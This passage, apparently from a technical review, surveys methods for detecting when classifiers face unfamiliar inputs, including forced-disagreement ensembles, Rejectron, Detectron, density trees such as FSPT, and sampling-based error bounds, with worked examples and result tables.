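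The method nevertheless improved results on photographs. Jain and colleagues trained networks to predict age from 2,000 photographs of men, holding out the oldest 10% of people for testing. The method lowered log loss on this group from 1.31 to 1.13. An older method that encourages differences only on the training photographs lowered it to 1.17, about three-quarters of the improvement, so most of the benefit did not require disagreement on random images.

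### Disagreement on unlabelled data

Unlabelled examples from where a system will be used are more realistic than random inputs. In *Agree to Disagree*, Pagliardini, Jaggi and colleagues (2022) trained one network normally, then trained a second to fit the same labels while contradicting the first on unlabelled out-of-distribution (OOD) data. They trained the networks one after the other because training both at once was unstable.

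The method is designed to counter simplicity bias. On Shah and colleagues' images of a digit above a vehicle, an ordinary network used only the digit. Suppose the unlabelled images include trucks beneath zeros. A second network that also used only the digit would agree with the first on these images, but one that used the vehicle would disagree and still fit the training labels. The resulting ensemble's members would disagree about a truck beneath a zero, which would be a useful warning.

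If the two networks give class A probabilities p₁ and p₂, the penalty for agreeing on an unlabelled input is

−ln[p₁(1 − p₂) + (1 − p₁)p₂].

The expression in brackets is the probability that labels drawn independently from the two predictions would differ. If both networks give A a probability of 0.9, the penalty is 1.71. If the second network instead gives A a probability of 0.1, the penalty falls to 0.20.

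Pagliardini and colleagues justify the method with an upper bound on error, which ordinary disagreement does not provide. They assume that some function is optimal on both the training data and the new data. If that function's labels are correct, the first network's error rate on the new data cannot exceed its rate of disagreement with the function that disagrees with it most there while still fitting the training data. The second network approximates this most-disagreeing function. If it disagrees with the first network less than that function does, the measured disagreement can be lower than the error rate.

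In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) use one network with several output layers, called heads. They point out that two heads can disagree without using different features, since one could reverse the other's predictions on the unlabelled data. They therefore train the heads to make statistically independent predictions on those data, using a penalty that is highest when one head's prediction fully determines the other's, whether they always agree or always differ. With two equally common classes, independent heads disagree on half the inputs. They also add a loss term that discourages a head from giving every unlabelled input the same label.

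In a two-dimensional example, 20 heads learned straight boundaries that covered the range consistent with the training data. This is much closer to sampling the whole version space than repeatedly running a learner that always picks the midpoint threshold.

Lee and colleagues use disagreement to decide which new examples to label, then keep the head that is most accurate on them. In tests where a misleading feature predicted the training labels perfectly, their method used four new labels and outperformed two fine-tuning methods that used 128. This is good evidence that the heads learned different features, but the tests measured the accuracy of the chosen head, not how well disagreement identifies errors.

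Both methods control disagreement only on data similar to the unlabelled examples. Suppose a hospital collects unlabelled scans from a second clinic that prints its name on every image. A second network could learn to contradict the first whenever the name appears, without learning anything new about the disease. The two networks might then agree again on scans from a third clinic, and more unlabelled scans from the second clinic would not prevent this.

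### Searching for a dissenter

Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Perturbations*, turn the search for a contrary model into a reject option with a guarantee. Their algorithm, Rejectron, needs labelled training examples and a batch of unlabelled test inputs. It first trains a classifier in the usual way, then repeats these steps:

1. Search for a function in the same class that fits every training example and contradicts the classifier on as many accepted test inputs as possible.
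2. If it contradicts the classifier on more than a share ε of the batch, reject every input where the two differ.
3. Otherwise, stop and use the classifier on the inputs that remain.

Each round that continues rejects more than a fraction ε of the batch, so there are at most 1/ε such rounds. The search is an ordinary training run on an artificial data set. The data set contains each of the n training examples n + 1 times with its usual label, and each accepted test input once with the opposite of the classifier's label. There are at most n accepted test inputs, so disagreeing with the classifier on all of them never outweighs an error on a single training example.

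Like the version-space guarantee, the proof assumes that the true function belongs to the class and the labels are correct. If the classifier's errors on accepted inputs made up more than a share ε of the batch, the true function would be one of the disagreeing functions the algorithm searches for. The search would have found it or a function that disagrees with the classifier even more often, so the algorithm could not have stopped.

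Rejectron also rejects few familiar inputs, because it never rejects a training example. With n training examples and n test inputs, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the error rate and the rejection rate on familiar inputs are both at most

√(2d log₂(2n) / n) + log₂(1/δ) / n,

when ε has this value. Here d is the VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the class can label in every possible way. For d = 10, n = 100,000 and δ = 5%, the limit is about 6%. If d is a million, as it could be for a large neural network, the limit stays above 100% until n exceeds 50 million.

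Unlike El-Yaniv and Wiener's consistent selective strategy, Rejectron ignores disagreement on a small share of the batch. This allows a few errors, but it lets Rejectron answer most familiar inputs.

The algorithm can therefore accept a rare input that it would reject if it were common. Suppose the class contains both thresholds and intervals, and a batch has 99 drug doses of 7 and one of 100. An interval that ends at 9 fits the training data and disagrees with the threshold classifier at 100, but on only 1% of the batch. If ε is 5%, that is too little disagreement to trigger a rejection, so the algorithm stops and accepts the dose of 100. If 30 doses in the batch were 100, it would reject them all. If the class contains only thresholds, the algorithm accepts doses of 100 however many there are.

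The error rate also counts mistakes as a share of the whole batch, including rejected inputs. If Rejectron rejects 90% of a batch and the error rate is 5%, half of the answers it gives are wrong. It may have to reject that much, because there is no fixed limit on how many unfamiliar inputs it rejects. If 30% of test inputs come from a region absent from training and the rest are familiar, the rejection rate can be up to 30 percentage points higher than on familiar inputs. If the training and test distributions don't overlap, the rejection rate can reach 100%.

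Label noise makes the guarantee harder to achieve. Suppose the best available function is wrong on a share η of both training and test data. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no method can then guarantee that both the test error and the rejection rate on familiar data are below √(η/8). With η = 2%, that limit is 5%.

Their experiment tested a simpler variant of Rejectron. They trained classifiers on eight lower-case letters and used a test batch with equal numbers of lower-case and capital letters. They trained a model to tell training inputs from test inputs, rather than searching for a dissenter, and rejected inputs that the model clearly classed as test inputs. This gave low error and rejected few lower-case letters. SelectiveNet, an existing method that never sees the test batch, also did well and rejected almost only capitals.

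The methods differed when the batch contained thousands of nearly identical copies of letters that a classifier had got wrong. SelectiveNet got these copies wrong. A single copy looks like an ordinary letter, so it gives no reason for rejection, but thousands stand out in a batch. The simpler method used that information. The experiment therefore supports examining test inputs together, but it does not test the search for a dissenter.

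### Alarms for a whole batch

Large neural networks can fit almost any labels, so for nearly every new input, even one similar to the training data, there is a network that fits the training data but disagrees with the other models about that input. The existence of such a network is therefore weak evidence that a prediction is unreliable, and a practical method has to account for how easily training produces one.

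*A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift* (Ginsberg et al., 2022) uses this idea to test whether a batch of inputs has shifted in a way that could harm a classifier's performance. Its method, Detectron, trains models to agree with the classifier on the training data and disagree with it on the new batch. This should be difficult if the new inputs belong to the region where the classifier generalises, so an unusually high disagreement rate is evidence of a shift. For example, if the trained models usually disagree with the classifier on one or two of ten familiar inputs but disagree on seven of ten new ones, this suggests that the new batch has shifted.

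Ginsberg and colleagues report that Detectron detected shifts in image and tabular data better than the leading alternatives, especially with as few as ten test examples. *Flows and Diffusions on the Neural Manifold* (2025) builds on Detectron because the method needs little tuning and performs best among such methods with fewer than 100 samples. Detecting shifts from small batches matters in practice because an operator would like a warning before the system has processed thousands of unfamiliar cases.

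*Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) describes D3M, which does not need the training data once the system is in use. D3M measures the largest disagreement with the classifier on a new batch and compares it with a stored distribution of such values. It raises an alarm if the new value is in the top α of that distribution. With α = 5%, about one in 20 batches that resemble the training data should trigger a false alarm, or roughly one every three weeks for a hospital that checks one batch a day.

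D3M also samples models at random from an approximate posterior instead of searching for the one that disagrees most. This takes less computation, but some of the sampled models may not fit the training data as required. Random sampling can also miss the model that disagrees most, a weakness of ordinary ensembles that the deliberate search was meant to avoid.

Detectron and D3M test each batch of inputs as a whole, so an alarm does not identify which predictions are wrong, and a batch that passes can still contain a few unusual inputs.

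### The cost of forced disagreement

When a model trained to disagree contradicts the classifier, the training data allow another answer, but the classifier may still be right. Suppose the task in the images of digits above vehicles was to read the digit. The first network would classify a truck beneath a zero correctly, yet the second would contradict it. An operator who rejected such images would lose correct predictions. The same would happen at the courier company if snow did not affect deliveries.

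Goldwasser and colleagues warn that abstaining can do harm by withholding labels that would have been correct, and that rejection rates can differ between groups of people. A model would tend to abstain more often on a group with few training examples. They note that collecting more representative data may be better than rejecting those cases.

Whether rejecting unfamiliar inputs is worthwhile depends on how often the classifier would have been right on them. If a rejection is one-fifth as bad as an error, as in the example of Chow's rule, rejecting 100 inputs is as bad as making 20 errors. That is worthwhile if the classifier would have made 40 errors on those inputs, but not if it would have made 10. The dissenters can contradict the classifier equally often in both cases, so the operator needs labels for some of the unfamiliar inputs to know which case applies.

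## Can the input space be divided by where the training data lie?

The input space can be divided by where the training data lie, at least when each input has only a few features. Mapping the training examples is a more direct way to find regions with too little data than training models to disagree. A system can then withhold predictions in those regions. The map marks the same regions whether or not the models agree, but it contains no information about whether their predictions are right.

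### Training points against uniform points

Hooker (2004), in *Diagnosing extrapolation*, turned the search for empty regions into a classification problem. One class consists of the training inputs without their labels, and the other consists of artificial points spread uniformly over the input space. A classifier learns to tell the two classes apart. If the classes are equally large, the ideal classifier gives an input x this probability of being a uniform point:

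R(x) = u(x) / (u(x) + t(x)),

where u is the density of the uniform points and t is the density of the training points. Munson and Kegelmeyer (2012), in *Estimating Extrapolation Risk in Supervised Machine Learning*, call this quantity extrapolation risk. It is 1 where there are no training data, 0.5 where training points are exactly as dense as uniform ones, and 0.2 where they are four times as dense.

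*Diagnosing extrapolation* argues that training data usually fill only a small part of the input space because features are correlated, and that the data do not constrain a flexible model's predictions outside that region. A system can receive inputs outside it when conditions drift, someone mistypes a value, or an engineer searches for the input with the best predicted outcome. Methods for explaining models can also create such inputs. Scholbeck, Casalicchio and colleagues (2022), in *Marginal Effects for Non-Linear Prediction Functions*, give the example of estimating disease risk for an artificial patient who resembles nobody in the training data.

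Random points cannot cover the input space when there are many features. A decision tree does not need such a sample, because its regions are boxes and the expected number of uniform points in a box is proportional to the box's volume. Hooker therefore modified CART, a standard algorithm for building decision trees, to use the exact uniform distribution instead of a sample.

A single tree gives a rough estimate of the risk. Munson and Kegelmeyer compared single trees with forests of 100 trees on 40 artificial data sets for which they knew the true risk. They trained each tree in a forest on a resample of the data. The forest was more accurate on all 40 data sets, with an average error of about 0.10 compared with 0.17 for the single tree. The trees had to be pruned to prevent overfitting. In one example, the error was 0.095 with pruning and 0.207 without.

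### The Feature Space Partitioning Tree

In *Towards Safe Machine Learning for CPS*, Gu and Easwaran (2019) based a reject option on the same comparison. CPS are cyber-physical systems, such as robots and chemical plants, where a wrong prediction can cause physical harm.

An ensemble's vote shares are a poor measure of confidence in regions without training data. Using them to measure confidence assumes that classifiers are least certain near their decision boundaries and more certain further away. That is reasonable where training examples of different classes overlap, because the examples determine where the boundary goes. In an empty region, the boundary's position may depend entirely on the kind of model. An input there can be far from every boundary and receive a unanimous vote, even with no training example nearby.

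The Feature Space Partitioning Tree (FSPT) starts with a box that spans the range of each feature in the training data and splits it repeatedly to separate dense regions from sparse ones. The quality of a split depends on the Gini index, which for two classes is 2p(1 − p), where p is the share of points in a region that are training points. The index is 0.5 for an even mixture and 0 for a region with only one kind of point.

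Suppose a single feature runs from 0 to 1 and there are 100 training points, with 99 spread evenly below 0.25 and one at 1. The tree adds 100 imaginary points spread uniformly over the same range, so the Gini index of the whole box is 0.5. A split at 0.25 puts 25 of the imaginary points on the left and 75 on the right.

| Region | Training points | Uniform points | Gini index | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
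| 0 to 0.25 | 99 | 25 | 0.32 | 0.80 |
| 0.25 to 1 | 1 | 75 | 0.03 | 0.01 |

Weighted by the number of points in each region, the Gini index after the split is (124 × 0.32 + 76 × 0.03)/200, or about 0.21. The gain is therefore 0.29. More generally, if a share c of the training points lies below a split at s, and the region has length 1, the weighted index is

cs/(c + s) + (1 − c)(1 − s)/(2 − c − s).

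The gap between two neighbouring training values can be split at infinitely many points, but Gu and Easwaran prove that the best of these is always at one end of the gap. The algorithm therefore needs to test only about two splits per training value.

With several features, the tree picks the split with the largest value of

gain × importance of the feature × share of the feature's full range that the region spans.

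This favours important features and makes the tree less likely to cut a region into ever thinner slices. In their experiments, Gu and Easwaran took the importance values from a random forest trained on the original prediction task.

Before each split, the tree resets the number of uniform points to the number of training points in the region. Without this reset, a tree that starts with 100 uniform points and halves the box along each of nine features would have an average of only about 0.2 uniform points left in each part. Further splits would then hardly change the Gini index, even if most of the region were empty. Munson and Kegelmeyer observed a failure of this kind in Hooker's trees, which sometimes classified inputs as low-risk too early.

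### When to stop splitting

The tree should stop splitting a region when its training points are spread evenly, because further splits would only produce smaller regions of the same density. The gain from a split is then close to zero, but it can also be close to zero when the points are spread unevenly. Suppose two features are always equal and each is spread evenly from 0 to 1, so the training points lie along the diagonal of a square. No first split has any gain, although most of the square is empty. If the tree splits the first feature at 0.5 anyway, all the points in the left half have a second feature below 0.5, and splitting that half on the second feature at 0.5 gains 0.17.

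Gu and Easwaran use a counter to decide when the tree should stop splitting. The counter increases by one whenever the gain from a split is negligible and returns to zero after a useful split. Splitting stops when the counter passes a limit, which can be higher for regions with more training points. If a region has very few training points, splitting can stop at once.

That last rule matters in the one-feature example. The region from 0.25 to 1 contains a single training point, at its right-hand end. If splitting continued, the tree could put that point in a region of almost no width, where it would receive a score near 1, and the region would look well covered despite containing only one example.

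### The score and the two thresholds

The score of a region adds up one term for each feature:

score = Σ importance × n / (n + w × E),

where n is the number of training points in the region, w is the share of the feature's full range that the region spans, and E is a constant. Gu and Easwaran set E to the number of training points divided by the number of features. In the example there is one feature with an importance of 1, so E is 100. The left region scores 99/(99 + 0.25 × 100), or 0.80, and the right region scores 1/(1 + 0.75 × 100), or 0.01.

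With one feature, the score equals 1 minus the estimated extrapolation risk. The score measures relative density, not the amount of data. With ten times as many training points in the same proportions, the right-hand region would hold ten points instead of one but still score 0.01, because E would also be ten times as large.

For predictions of quantities, the system rejects any input whose region scores below a threshold. For classification it uses two thresholds and accepts a prediction only if

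model's confidence ≥ t₁ and region's score ≥ t₂.

The confidence threshold is needed because classes can overlap in a dense region, and the score threshold because a classifier can be confident in a sparse one. Gu and Easwaran concede that a classifier may be right every time in a sparse region far from the decision boundary, but they regard such success as luck because too little evidence supports it.

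### Accuracy in dense and sparse regions

Gu and Easwaran tested whether predictions in higher-scoring regions were more accurate. They predicted the silica content of iron ore from 22 features and the torque of a robot arm's joint from 21. In both cases, rejecting predictions with very low scores reduced the average and the largest errors.

They also tested classifiers that diagnose breast cancer from 30 features of a cell image, and others that choose a mobile robot's next move from 24 sensor readings. They kept only predictions whose confidence reached the first threshold, then divided these by region score. The table shows some of the results.

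| Task and model | Confidence threshold | Score threshold | Accuracy, higher-scoring regions | Accuracy, other regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancer, neural network | 0.80 | 0.20 | 91.6% | 82.1% |
| Cancer, neural network | 0.80 | 0.40 | 90.7% | 87.9% |
| Cancer, Gaussian process | 0.60 | 0.60 | 97.5% | 93.9% |
| Cancer, support vector machine | 0.80 | 0.60 | 98.5% | 98.9% |
| Robot, neural network | 0.90 | 0.60 | 93.0% | 91.8% |
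| Robot, Gaussian process | 0.70 | 0.30 | 98.9% | 98.9% |
| Robot, support vector machine | 0.90 | 0.90 | 95.9% | 96.0% |

The first row shows the largest gain. Accuracy differed by more than nine percentage points between the higher-scoring regions and the others, but the network's average confidence barely differed, at 99.2% in the higher-scoring regions and 98.1% in the others. The other gains are smaller, and some settings show no gain or a slight reversal. Gu and Easwaran give no margins of error for these accuracies, so the small differences may be due to chance.

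Even in the best result, where a quarter of the predictions fell in low-scoring regions, the network was wrong on only 17.9% of those predictions. That is below the 20% error rate above which rejection was worthwhile in the earlier example of Chow's rule, so rejecting all of them would have done slightly more harm than good.

The test points were also easy in one respect, because Gu and Easwaran drew them at random from the same data sets as the training points. Few therefore came from truly empty regions, which are the reason for building the tree. The paper includes a harder case only as an illustration. A support vector machine learned when a robot should turn sharply right, using sensor readings from a small part of the input space. It was almost 100% accurate on the training data and only 66% accurate on the test data, yet it was very confident far from the training readings. The tree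 gave most of the empty space low scores, but Gu and Easwaran do not report how accurate the classifier was at each score.

### Beyond the edge of the box

FSPT's box ends at the smallest and largest training values, so the tree has no region for inputs beyond them. Suppose the doses in a drug trial are spread evenly from 0 to 8. The tree would not split this range, so it becomes one dense region with no boundary above 8. Software that only follows the tree's rules would put a dose of 100 in that region and give it the same score as a dose of 7. Random forests predict the same value at any distance beyond the training data because of the same weakness.

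A range check would catch the dose of 100. Andonovikj, Džeroski and Boškoski (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Extrapolation in Bayesian Oblique Trees*, use a related check inside each final region of a tree. When an input falls outside the training data in its region, the tree switches to a Gaussian process to extrapolate. They report substantial gains in extrapolation. A system could also use such a check to reject the input instead.

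Another solution is to make the box larger, but the scores depend on its size. If the box in the one-feature example ran from 0 to 10, the region below 0.25 would cover 2.5% of it, and that region's score would rise from 0.80 to 0.98 with the same data. An engineer who widens the box therefore has to choose a new threshold.

### A direct comparison with an ensemble

Gu and Easwaran did not compare their scores with ensemble disagreement, but Munson and Kegelmeyer had earlier made a similar comparison using Hooker's trees. Their ensemble was a set of decision trees trained on resampled data. They measured disagreement by the vote margin, which is the difference between the two leading classes' shares of the vote. If 100 trees vote 65 to 35, the margin is 0.30.

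In one test, the ensemble learned to separate *New York Times* articles about the New York region from paid death notices. The test set also included articles about real estate, which the researchers had left out of training. The vote margin was worse than random guessing at finding these articles, so the trees tended to agree more about the unfamiliar topic than about the familiar ones. A forest of Hooker's trees did better. One of the nine input features was important for recognising real estate articles, but the ensemble ignored it because it was not needed to separate the two training topics. Hooker's trees used the feature because they learn where the inputs lie, whatever their labels.

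With a malware classifier, however, the vote margin detected errors better than Hooker's trees did. The classifier was trained on 18,588 programs collected in 2010 and tested on 16,432 from 2011. Munson and Kegelmeyer suggest that more of the errors came from overlap between harmful and harmless programs than from unusual programs.

They also describe an application at Sandia National Laboratories, where they worked. A classifier with about 100 features was accurate overall but had trouble with rare anomalies. Analysts checked 75 of its confident predictions for which the forest gave a high extrapolation risk, and 70 were outliers that needed a person's attention. They did not check a comparable sample of low-risk predictions, so the result doesn't show how many outliers the forest missed.

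A 2013 follow-up report, *Builtin vs. auxiliary detection of extrapolation risk*, compares two scores taken from the classifier against two separate models of where the training data lie. The separate models detected extrapolation more reliably, but the report recommends combining both kinds. The simplest combination rejects an input if either score is high. This would catch both the unfamiliar articles and the ambiguous programs, but it would also produce the false alarms of both scores.

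### Many features and irrelevant features

Gu and Easwaran consider their tree suitable only for tables with few features. Each final region must contain at least one training point, which limits how finely the tree can divide the space. With 512 training points, a balanced tree can make only nine successive splits before each region holds a single point. If there are 30 features, every region then spans the full range of at least 21 of them. An input with an unusual combination of values for those features gets the same score as an ordinary input in the same region.

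Irrelevant features cause a different problem. If a score used only the number of points per unit of volume, every feature would count equally, and a region that was very thin along one feature would look dense however wide it was along the others. FSPT scores each feature separately for this reason. Suppose there are 100 training points and two equally important features, so E is 50. A region contains 50 points, spans the full range of the first feature, and covers 1% of the range of the second. Its score is

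0.5 × 50/(50 + 50) + 0.5 × 50/(50 + 0.5) = 0.75.

If the first feature has an importance of 0.9 and the second 0.1, the score falls to 0.55, because the region is narrow only along the second feature, which hardly matters.

Measuring importance accurately is difficult, and Gu and Easwaran note that a feature can matter in one region and not in another. More fundamentally, importance reflects only what the model needed to predict the training labels. The feature that identified real estate articles would have had almost no importance by this standard. A random forest trained on the courier company's summer data would likewise give snow no importance. The box would also have no width along the snow dimension, so FSPT would ignore 10 centimetres of snow.

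Hooker's trees don't weight features by importance, but they can still ignore some irrelevant ones. When Munson and Kegelmeyer added nine features of uniform noise to the newspaper data, the forest made almost no use of them. This is expected, because training points and uniform points are distributed the same way along such a feature. The trees would still split on an irrelevant feature whose values form clusters. If most of a hospital's scans came from one model of scanner, for example, the trees could treat scans from other models as risky even if the scanner made no difference to the diagnosis.

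### Uncertainty envelopes

One can also divide the input space by where models agree. Bailey, Everson and colleagues (2004), in *Representing classifier confidence in the safety critical domain*, call the region of insufficient agreement an uncertainty envelope. They draw thousands of classifiers from an approximate Bayesian posterior and average their predictions. An input lies inside the envelope if the share of classifiers that vote against the averaged prediction exceeds a threshold. With 5,000 classifiers and a threshold of zero, a single contrary vote is enough. This last rule resembles the consistent selective strategy, but it uses a sample of models instead of the whole version space.

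The uncertainty envelope can distinguish between inputs that have the same average probability. Suppose the average probability of class A is 70% at two inputs. At one input, every classifier gives A about 70%, so the vote is unanimous. At the other, the probabilities range from 30% to 100%, so some classifiers vote for B. A conventional reject option based on the average treats the two inputs alike, but an envelope with a strict threshold includes only the input with a split vote.

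Bailey and colleagues wanted classifiers in safety-critical systems to be less certain far from the training data, so they used ones that compare each input with its nearest training examples and give the chosen class a lower probability as the distance grows. But a vote does not record how certain each classifier is. If all 5,000 classifiers give class A a probability of 51%, the vote is still unanimous and the input lies outside the envelope. Rejecting it would require a second threshold on the average probability.

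*A Bayesian Methodology for Estimating Uncertainty of Decisions in Safety-Critical Systems* (2010) applies the same idea to ensembles of decision trees. Confidence in a class is the share of trees that vote for it, and the system accepts a prediction if this share reaches a chosen level. In the original drug data, doses up to 2 did nothing and doses from 6 to 8 worked, so the trees would all give the same answer for a dose of 100, and confidence would be 100%. An envelope can separate clear cases from those near a class boundary where the trees disagree, but it cannot reliably find regions without training data.

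### Know, may know and don't know

Virani, Iyer and Yang (2020), in *Justification-Based Reliability in Machine Learning*, distinguish contested regions from empty ones. They borrow the idea of justified belief from the philosophy of knowledge. A network's prediction counts as a belief, and the labels of nearby training examples can justify it. For each new input, the method collects the labels of all training examples within a fixed radius. It then reports one of three outcomes:

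- "I know", if all those labels match the prediction;
- "I may know", if some match the prediction and others don't;
- "I don't know", if there are no neighbours or none of their labels match.

With the drug data and a radius of 1, the method returns "I know" for a dose of 7.5, because the neighbouring doses of 7 and 8 both worked. For doses of 4 and 100, it finds no neighbours and returns "I don't know". With a radius of 2, it returns "I may know" for a dose of 4, because the neighbouring dose of 2 was ineffective and that of 6 was effective. With a radius of 200, every dose has neighbours of both kinds, so the method always returns "I may know". Virani and colleagues choose the radius that gives the most "I know" answers on held-out data.

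They also tried a fixed number of nearest examples instead of a fixed radius. This adapts to dense and sparse regions, but it always finds neighbours, however distant. At a dose of 100, the three nearest examples are 6, 7 and 8, so the method would report "I know".

Distances between raw inputs such as pixels measure similarity poorly, so the method also measures distances between the network's internal activations. It combines the labels found at each chosen layer and returns "I don't know" if any layer has no neighbours. The table compares both versions with a threshold on softmax confidence. Each cell gives the share of inputs accepted as known, then the accuracy on those inputs.

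| Test inputs | Softmax threshold | Nearest examples | Fixed radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Power grid stability, ordinary | 66%, 99.5% | 69%, 99.0% | 62%, 99.2% |
| Power grid stability, large noise | 93%, 43% | 78%, 46% | 0.1%, 75% |
| Handwritten digits, ordinary | 62%, 99.8% | 67%, 99.9% | 59%, 99.7% |
| Handwritten digits, adversarial | 85%, 3% | 22%, 3% | 0% |
| Traffic signs, adversarial | 63%, 6% | 41%, 10% | 14%, 2% |

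The fixed radius rejected almost all the noisy and adversarial inputs except the traffic signs, while the softmax threshold accepted most of them. On ordinary inputs, the three methods performed about equally well. The comparison did not include an ensemble, so it shows only that a fixed radius can be safer than a single network's confidence.

The fixed radius also rejected many good predictions. Under it, 41% of ordinary digits were not labeled "I know", although the network classified 91% of those digits correctly. Having training data nearby did not guarantee a correct answer either. On grid data with moderate noise, the method accepted 53% of inputs as known, and 14% of those predictions were wrong.

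Virani and colleagues acknowledge that searching for neighbours takes too much computation in the large layers of modern networks and that the method must store the training data. They consider choosing a distance measure the most important difficulty, because two inputs with similar pixel values can differ in meaning.

### Regions drawn by the network

A ReLU network already divides the input space into polytopes, so a natural idea is to count the training examples in each one. For a polytope with n examples, a standard inequality says that, with 95% probability, the true error rate exceeds the measured one by at most

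√(ln 40 / 2n).

This is 14 percentage points for 100 examples, 68 for four, and infinite for none. *Test Sample Accuracy Scales with Training Sample Density in Neural Networks* (Ji, Pascanu and colleagues, 2021) reports that in deep networks, the overwhelming majority of test inputs fall in polytopes without any training examples. Simply counting the training examples in each polytope would therefore lead to rejecting nearly every input, including those the network handles well.

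Ji and colleagues solve this by also using examples from similar polytopes. A polytope's activation pattern lists which units are on and which are off. An example whose pattern differs from the new input's in h units gets a weight of exp(−h²/2ρ²), where ρ controls how quickly the weight falls as h grows. With ρ = 2, a difference of two units gives a weight of 0.61, and a difference of ten gives about four millionths. The weights define a density for every polytope, including those with no training examples. The resulting bound on the error rate has two parts, the weighted error on the training examples and a term inversely proportional to the density.

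To save computation, the experiments used only the network's last layer of ReLU units. The method was tuned on familiar images, without OOD data. For two networks trained on CIFAR-10, the table gives the AUROC for detecting house numbers as OOD.

| Score | VGG16 | ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Density over activation patterns | 89% | 92% |
| Distance to the nearest cluster of features | 87% | 89% |
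| Entropy | 87% | 86% |
| MC dropout | 78% | 84% |
| Gaussian process on learned features | 84% | 47% |
| Distance to the nearest class in feature space | 81% | 46% |
| Density estimated by a residual flow | 8% | 8% |

The density over activation patterns had the highest AUROC with both networks, although its lead over the next-best scores was within the variation between runs. Averaged over all settings, it detected unfamiliar images slightly better than entropy, but entropy was slightly better at finding errors on familiar ones. The comparison included MC dropout but no deep ensemble.

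The last row shows that even a sophisticated density estimator can fail badly at recognising unfamiliar images. A residual flow is a network trained to estimate how probable an input is. An AUROC of 8% means that it nearly always rated house numbers as more probable than the photographs it had learned from.

Activation patterns have another weakness far from the data. Once an input moving away from the data enters its final, unbounded polytope, its activation pattern and density score stop changing. If that pattern is similar to those of many training examples, the method will accept the input at any distance.

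### Density in learned features

For images, Gu and Easwaran suggest applying their tree to features from a network's last layers, which might represent an eye or a tail, instead of to pixels. Mukhoti and colleagues' Deep Deterministic Uncertainty (DDU) also measures density in learned features. It trains one classifier, then fits a bell curve in feature space to each class's training examples. Low density under these curves indicates epistemic uncertainty, and the entropy of the classifier's output indicates aleatoric uncertainty. Together, the two measures can distinguish an input where two well-represented classes overlap from one that resembles no training example. If five ensemble members all predict 50/50, their predictions don't show which of these cases applies.

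Feature density fails when a network maps different inputs to the same features, a problem known as feature collapse. Suppose weight decay has reduced the weight on snow to zero in the courier company's model, and the only learned feature is w₁ × distance. A 10-kilometre delivery through 10 centimetres of snow then has the same feature value as a 10-kilometre delivery in July. The density at that value is high, so the system accepts the prediction. Feature density could fail in the same way for networks that read the digit and ignore the vehicle below it. If their features represent only the digit, an image with a zero above a truck has the same feature density as one with a zero above a car.

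Doak and Darling's *Preliminary Results for Using Uncertainty and Out-of-distribution Detection to Identify Unreliable Predictions* argues more generally that most methods for estimating uncertainty also learn from data, so they can have the same gaps as the model they are supposed to check. Feature density is especially prone to this problem because it uses the model's own features.

DDU reduces collapse by restricting how the network can change distances. Spectral normalisation limits how much each layer can stretch the distance between two inputs, and residual connections add each layer's input to its output, which helps keep different inputs apart. The limit on stretching is not enough alone, because a layer that maps every input to the same point also satisfies it. Some collapse is unavoidable if the features have fewer dimensions than the inputs, because a continuous function must then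 give some different inputs the same features.

Checking the raw inputs as well catches some of these cases. Within a radius of 5 in the courier's raw data, the delivery through 10 centimetres of snow has no neighbours, so Virani and colleagues' method would output "I don't know" even if the learned feature were close to the training data. It would give the same output if the second feature were the driver's badge number and a new driver had joined the company. The input data alone cannot distinguish the snow from the new badge number, so the company would need labelled deliveries to learn which rejections are justified.

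## Can sampling and testing show which regions deserve confidence?

Sampling and testing can show that a region deserves confidence if someone can label enough random inputs from it. A labelled test measures correctness directly, so it can reveal even a mistake that every ensemble member shares. Ensemble votes and maps of the training data are only indirect evidence that a prediction is right.

Suppose an engineer draws n independent inputs from a region, labels them, and finds that the system was right every time. If its true error rate in the region were p, the probability of such a clean result would be (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence limit is the value of p that makes this probability 5%, which is approximately

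p = ln 20 / n ≈ 3/n.

Three hundred tests without an error support an upper bound of 1% on the error rate, and 3,000 support a bound of 0.1%. One error in the 300 tests would raise the first bound to about 1.6%.

The engineer must choose the regions before seeing the results, and the more regions there are, the less confident the engineer can be that every bound holds. Among 100 bounds that each hold with 95% confidence, up to five can be expected to fail. To be 95% confident in all 100 at once, with each bound set at 1%, the engineer needs about 760 clean tests per region, or 76,000 labels in total.

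### Rare cases inside a region

The bound applies to the distribution the test inputs came from, so it can hold while the system fails completely on part of the region. Suppose a region contains the scans of patients in their sixties, and one scan in 1,000 shows an implant that the system always mistakes for a tumour. A random sample of 300 scans has a 74% chance of containing no implants. If the system is right on all other scans, its error rate in the region is 0.1%, so the 1% bound holds. But at a clinic where a fifth of these patients have the implant, the error rate would be 20%.

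Treating scans with implants as a separate region would solve the problem, but someone would first have to suspect that implants are the cause. Finding 300 scans with implants would also require sampling about 300,000 scans at random.

### Weighting each cell by how often it occurs

A system's overall error rate depends on how often its inputs fall in each region. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Assessing the Reliability of Deep Learning Classifiers Through Robustness Evaluation*, divide the input space into small cells and compute

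overall error rate = Σ (share of use in the cell × error rate in the cell).

The cells' shares of use form the operational profile, a software engineering term for how people will use a program. If cells with error rates of 0.1%, 1% and 50% receive 70%, 29% and 1% of the inputs, the overall error rate is 0.86%, and more than half of it comes from the least-used cell.

Labelling hundreds of inputs in every cell would be impractical, so Zhao and colleagues use one labelled example to check the network's predictions at any number of random points in its cell. They assume that every input in a cell has the same true label, and they make the cells slightly narrower than the smallest distance between two examples with different labels. In their main example, which has two features and two classes, that distance is 0.004013, so they divide a unit square into 250 × 250 cells. If a cell contains examples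 of both classes, they count every prediction in it as wrong. They estimate the operational profile without labels, by smoothing the density of the data.

This method has a serious weakness in cells that contain no labelled examples, because Zhao and colleagues treat the network's most common prediction there as the true label. If the network gives the same wrong answer throughout such a cell, the method estimates an error rate of 0% when the true rate is 100%. They acknowledge that this is a strong assumption, and suggest paying people to label regions where the network does very badly, if someone finds a way to detect those regions.

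| Data | Cells tested | Error on test set | Estimated error in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main example | 62,500 | 1.8% | 0.5% |
| Artificial, sparse | 62,500 | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Artificial, dense | 250,000 | 0.8% | 0.5% |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 170,000 | 2.4% | 3.7% |
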